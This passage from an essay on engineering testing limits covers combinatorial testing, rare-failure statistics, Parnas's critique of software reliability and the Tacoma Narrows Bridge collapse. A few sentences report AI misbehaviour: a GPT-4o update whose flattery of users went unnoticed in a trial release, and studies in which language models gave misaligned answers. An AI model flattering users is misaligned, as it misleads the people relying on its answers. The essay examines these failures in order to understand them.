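The 211 tests cannot show whether the assumption is true. If the system fails whenever three particular features all change, it will fail in 131,072 of the designs, an eighth of the total. None of the 211 tests would reveal this, because none changes more than two features.

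For features that vary smoothly, the assumption has some mathematical support. If an engineer changes two features by a small amount d, their separate effects are roughly proportional to d and their interaction to d². Halving both changes therefore halves the separate effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter. If the changes are small enough, the interaction hardly matters. This argument does not apply to features that are either present or absent.

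The US standards agency NIST examined failures in many types of software and found that one or two parameters had caused most of them. In a NASA database, 67 percent of the failures required only one particular parameter value, and 98 percent required no more than three. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that nobody has found a failure that needed more than six parameters. Such failures would be the hardest to find, so their absence from the records is weaker evidence than it may seem.

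Finding a failure takes far fewer tests than measuring every effect. For the 20 features, eight tests can include every pair of settings, so if a pair always causes a crash, at least one test will crash. One test keeps all the features at their current settings. In the other seven, each feature changes in a different set of four tests. There are 35 such sets, enough for 20 features. Any two sets of four must overlap, so any two features change together at least once. Because the sets differ, each feature also changes at least once without the other. But eight tests are too few to measure how much each of the 190 pairs of features affects performance.

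Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argue that if engineers knew that every fault in a system involved at most n parameters, testing all combinations of n parameters would be practically as good as testing everything. They add that nobody can know n in advance. Engineers have to estimate it from experience with similar systems, or from knowing that some parts cannot affect one another.

Automated experiments reduce the need for assumptions. A thousand machines running 12 tests an hour each could cover all 1,048,576 designs in less than four days. But every extra feature doubles the number of designs, and with 30 features the same machines would again need ten years. Automation would have greatly sped up Smeaton's trials of sail width and angle, but it cannot cover every wording of a question to a chatbot, because nobody can list them all.

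### Software without smooth curves

Interpolation depends on neighbouring designs behaving alike. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that this does not hold for software. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the US government on the computing needed for President Reagan's proposed missile defences, and submitted eight essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, distinguishes analog systems from digital ones. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of an analog system, such as a propeller, within its normal operating range. Small changes in the inputs cause correspondingly small changes in the outputs, so the system has "no hidden surprises". A digital system moves between separate states. Early digital systems had few enough states for engineers to test them all. Computer hardware has a great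 many, but manufacturers build most of it from copies of small parts that they can test exhaustively. Software has an enormous number of states and little of this repetition.

An eight-bit counter can hold any whole number from 0 to 255, and adding one to 255 returns it to 0. A tester who tries 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 gets the right answer every time. These results lie on a straight line, so the tester can't predict from them that the counter will show 0 instead of 256.

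Parnas slightly overstates the contrast, because a continuous curve can still be very steep. Thompson's circuit began to flicker after a modest change in temperature, and a little roughness on a wing can make the smooth airflow over it turbulent. Parnas allows for this by limiting his claim to the normal operating range, but an engineer without a theory may not know where that range ends.

Language models can respond to changes either gradually or abruptly. A model's probabilities vary continuously with its internal numbers, so a tiny training step changes them only slightly. But its inputs are separate words, and replacing one can change its answers sharply. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, a question about a fishing trip produced misaligned answers and one about a road trip did not.

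Parnas discussed two remedies. Programmers can divide software into small modules and analyse each completely, though they may still fail to foresee how the modules interact. They can also use logic to prove that a program is correct, which in 1985 was too difficult even for small systems. Google's engineers have since used such methods to check AlphaEvolve's changes to code and circuits.

A limited amount of theory can also make interpolation safe again. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) combined tests of a program with an analysis showing that its output changes in only one direction as the input increases. Suppose a square-root program with this property gives 10 for an input of 100 and 11 for an input of 121. For any input in between, the program's answer and the correct one must both lie between 10 and 11, so the error is less than 1. Two tests therefore limit the error across the whole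 interval, and tests at more closely spaced inputs would tighten the limit. The analysis only has to show that the output never reverses direction, not how the program works.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A system may also fail so rarely that tests never show it. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p and that the trials are independent. The probability that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this equal to 5 percent:

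(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can claim only that the risk is probably below 3 percent. The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work here because it gives a margin of zero when there have been no failures.

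The rule also limits what spot checks can show about a map. If an engineer tests 300 of the 1,048,576 designs at random and all 300 perform as the map predicts, the map could still be wrong about 1 percent of all the designs, which is more than 10,000.

Knowledge from outside the tests can lower the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines how to include it. In a simple version, experience with similar systems counts as m earlier trials without a failure, and the bound falls to about 3/(n + m). The result is only as reliable as the reason for thinking the systems are similar.

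For systems that people's lives depend on, the testing required becomes impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average. By the rule of three, a single copy would have to run for about 3.4 million years without failing to demonstrate the required rate.

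Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed one bug after another. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

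Running three separately written versions of the program and taking a majority vote may be more reliable, but how much more depends on whether the versions fail independently. If they do, and each fails on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But versions may fail together more often because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot establish independence at the low failure rates required, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

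Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test it ten times a second, they could run enough tests in about 16 days. The system would make few decisions in service, so each decision could carry a larger risk. Engineers can't use this shortcut for an aircraft's flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

Other specialists agree about the limit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding level, but recognises that these tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

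Defenders of performance maps can reply that most changes do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies running at once could complete in under two weeks. Defenders can also argue that a theory would not remove the difficulty, because an engineer who calculates a failure rate of one in a billion still cannot check it by experiment, and the calculation may leave something out.

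### Small changes, monitoring and safety margins

An engineer who cannot rule out a rare failure can still limit the harm it causes. Suppose an online service has a million uses a day, and an update causes a serious error once in 10,000 uses. Releasing the update to everyone would cause about 100 errors a day. Releasing it to 1 percent of users would cause about one a day, and by the rule of three there is a 95 percent chance of at least one error within three days. If the company notices the problem and withdraws the update after three days, the update will have caused about three errors instead of 300.

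This method works with an incomplete map because the trial release extends the map under the conditions of use. But someone must recognise the error, the harm must appear quickly, and the company must be able to undo the change. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o quickly, but its trial on a small group of users had not revealed the new version's flattery, because flattery does not look like an error to the person receiving it.

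Safety margins help when the map is slightly inaccurate. A company that needs 80 percent of a tablet to dissolve might use only settings for which its model predicts at least 85 percent. A propeller designer can likewise allow for the 8 percent by which flight results differed from Durand and Lesley's tunnel tests. In both cases, the engineer has to know which quantity needs the margin, because a margin on one quantity may be useless against a danger that nobody has considered.

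### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The best defense of performance maps is that engineers with a theory can also miss the variable that matters. On 7 November 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, four months after it opened. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading expert on suspension bridges and had followed the accepted theory.

The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* describes this "deflection theory", which Moisseiff had introduced to American suspension bridges in 1909. It showed that the weight of the deck and cables did much to keep a bridge steady, so designers could save steel by making the deck less stiff. They treated wind as a force that pushed the bridge sideways. Clark Eldridge, the state's engineer, had proposed supporting the Tacoma deck with open trusses 25 feet deep.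 Moisseiff replaced them with solid plate girders 8 feet deep and told the federal authorities that his changes would cut the cost from $11 million to $7 million.

The proportions of his bridge were far outside those of other recent bridges.

| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Depth of deck support ÷ span | Width ÷ span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 1/168 | 1/47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 1/209 | 1/31 |
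| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 1/350 | 1/72 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1950 | 2,800 | 1/85 | 1/47 |

The deck had moved up and down in the wind since its construction. On the morning of the collapse it was rising and falling 38 times a minute. Then it suddenly began to twist, more slowly but much more violently, tilting up to 45 degrees each way until it broke apart. People had watched the bridge closely for months, but no one took the up-and-down movement as a sign that it might fall.

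A three-member federal board investigated the failure. One member was Theodore von Kármán, whose laboratory had tested the Davis wing. The board's conclusions, reprinted in STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, were that the bridge was strong enough for all the static forces designers usually considered, including wind, but that the rules for static forces did not necessarily apply to moving ones. A larger margin against sideways pressure would not have addressed the problem.

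The designers could have learned from earlier failures. According to WSDOT, wind destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, but twentieth-century engineers attributed the early failures to heavy traffic and poor workmanship. A simple chart plotting bridges by weight and stiffness, and marking which had survived, might have helped Moisseiff more than his theory did.

### Wind-tunnel tests for the new bridge

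The state then turned to systematic tests. From 1941 to 1947 F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor who had filmed the collapse, tested models of the old bridge and its proposed replacement in a wind tunnel at the University of Washington. According to WSDOT, he built a complete model at one-fiftieth scale and models of sections of the deck. He varied the angle of the wind by up to 45 degrees either way, far more than the 5 degrees usual today. The new design, with open trusses 33 feet deep, was much more stable than the old one. When he added open grates to the roadway to let air through, the twisting almost disappeared. He and the designers also added more bracing and hydraulic shock absorbers. The tests cost about $88,000, a little over 1 percent of the estimated price of the new bridge, which opened in 1950 and still carries traffic.

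Other investigators mapped the effect of the deck's shape. *Aerodynamic stability of bridges* (1947), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, reports that many sections with solid girders were unstable unless they were shallow for their width, while truss sections were stable. The experimenters kept the models stationary, measured lift and twisting force at different angles, and inferred stability from the slopes of the curves. This inference required some theory of how forces produce motion.

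Theorists found it harder to predict these results. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, recalls that an early analysis of the collapse used the theory of wing vibration developed by Theodorsen, who had also studied NACA's cowlings. The theory assumes that air flows smoothly around a thin wing, but air breaks away from the blunt edges of a bridge deck. From the late 1960s Scanlan and his students kept the form of the wing equations and measured the numbers in them. In an early version, the twisting force on the deck is

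M = ½ρU²B²(b₁v + b₂w + b₃a)

where ρ is the density of the air, U is the wind speed, B is the width of the deck, v is its vertical speed, w is its speed of twisting and a is its angle. The experimenter finds b₁, b₂ and b₃ by moving a model in a wind tunnel.

The formula shows how a steady wind can destroy a bridge. Power is twisting force times twisting speed, so the middle term supplies power in proportion to b₂w². The wind takes energy out of the motion when b₂ is negative and adds energy when b₂ is positive, whichever way the deck is turning. Once it adds more than the structure can absorb, each twist is larger than the last. This can happen without the wind gusting in time with the bridge. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* notes that later researchers have rejected the explanation in older textbooks, which was resonance with such gusts.

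Predictions from measured coefficients came within 10 percent of the behaviour of a large model of Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge. Scanlan warns that similitude remains a weak point, because a small model's Reynolds number can be several orders of magnitude too low. Engineers usually assume that this matters little for sharp-edged shapes, but he calls that assumption mostly unverified. Even so, he knew of no comparable disaster since 1940. WSDOT reports that experts still disagree about parts of the explanation for the collapse, so engineers have built safe bridges for decades without a complete explanation.

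A flexible model in a wind tunnel responds to every force that acts on it, including any the engineer has not thought of, while a calculation includes only what the engineer has put into it. But someone must first decide to build and test such a model, and before 1940 neither the accepted theory nor the usual tests gave bridge designers a reason to do so.

### What a theory adds

The Tacoma case shows that having a theory does not guarantee safety, but also how much the engineers gained from a partial theory once they knew that motion mattered. Most obviously, a good theory tells engineers which variables they can ignore. Dimensional analysis let Durand and Lesley replace hundreds of measurements of each propeller with a single curve. Engineers who know that two parts of a machine cannot influence each other do not need to test them in combination. This knowledge gives them a reason to accept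 the assumption behind the 211 tests, which they could otherwise only hope was true. A wrong theory does harm by giving engineers the confidence to ignore something important.

Theory can also show when a performance map stops applying, for example when propeller tip speeds approach the speed of sound for Durand's charts, or when the surface is rough for the Davis wing.

Engineers may need theory most when choosing which outputs to measure, since no number of tests can reveal a side effect that nobody measures. Theodorsen's measurements of air pressure inside the cowling showed where drag arose, which measuring total drag could not. In Wang and colleagues' models, the toxic persona feature rose before the standard questions detected any misalignment. The researchers in both cases had no theory that could replace testing, but they knew just enough about the mechanism to measure something more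 informative.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person with a complete map would also understand the system. Woodward's account of explanation as answers to what-if questions suggests that the map provides at least some understanding. Stephen Grimm similarly holds that understanding something means grasping how it depends on other things and how it would respond if they changed. Others require more. Alison Hills says a person must be able to follow an explanation, put it in their own words and draw conclusions about similar cases. Henk de Regt's test is whether a scientist can recognise the typical consequences of a theory without calculating them exactly.

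Someone who can only look up values in a table would fail both Hills's test and de Regt's, but this doesn't make a change less safe if it stays within a complete and accurate map. The abilities those tests require become valuable when an engineer has to judge whether a new design is still similar enough to the old ones, or what else might go wrong with it. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge in the nineteenth century, had no equation for a twisting deck, but he knew that wind could wreck a light suspension bridge, and WSDOT reports that he designed his to withstand it.
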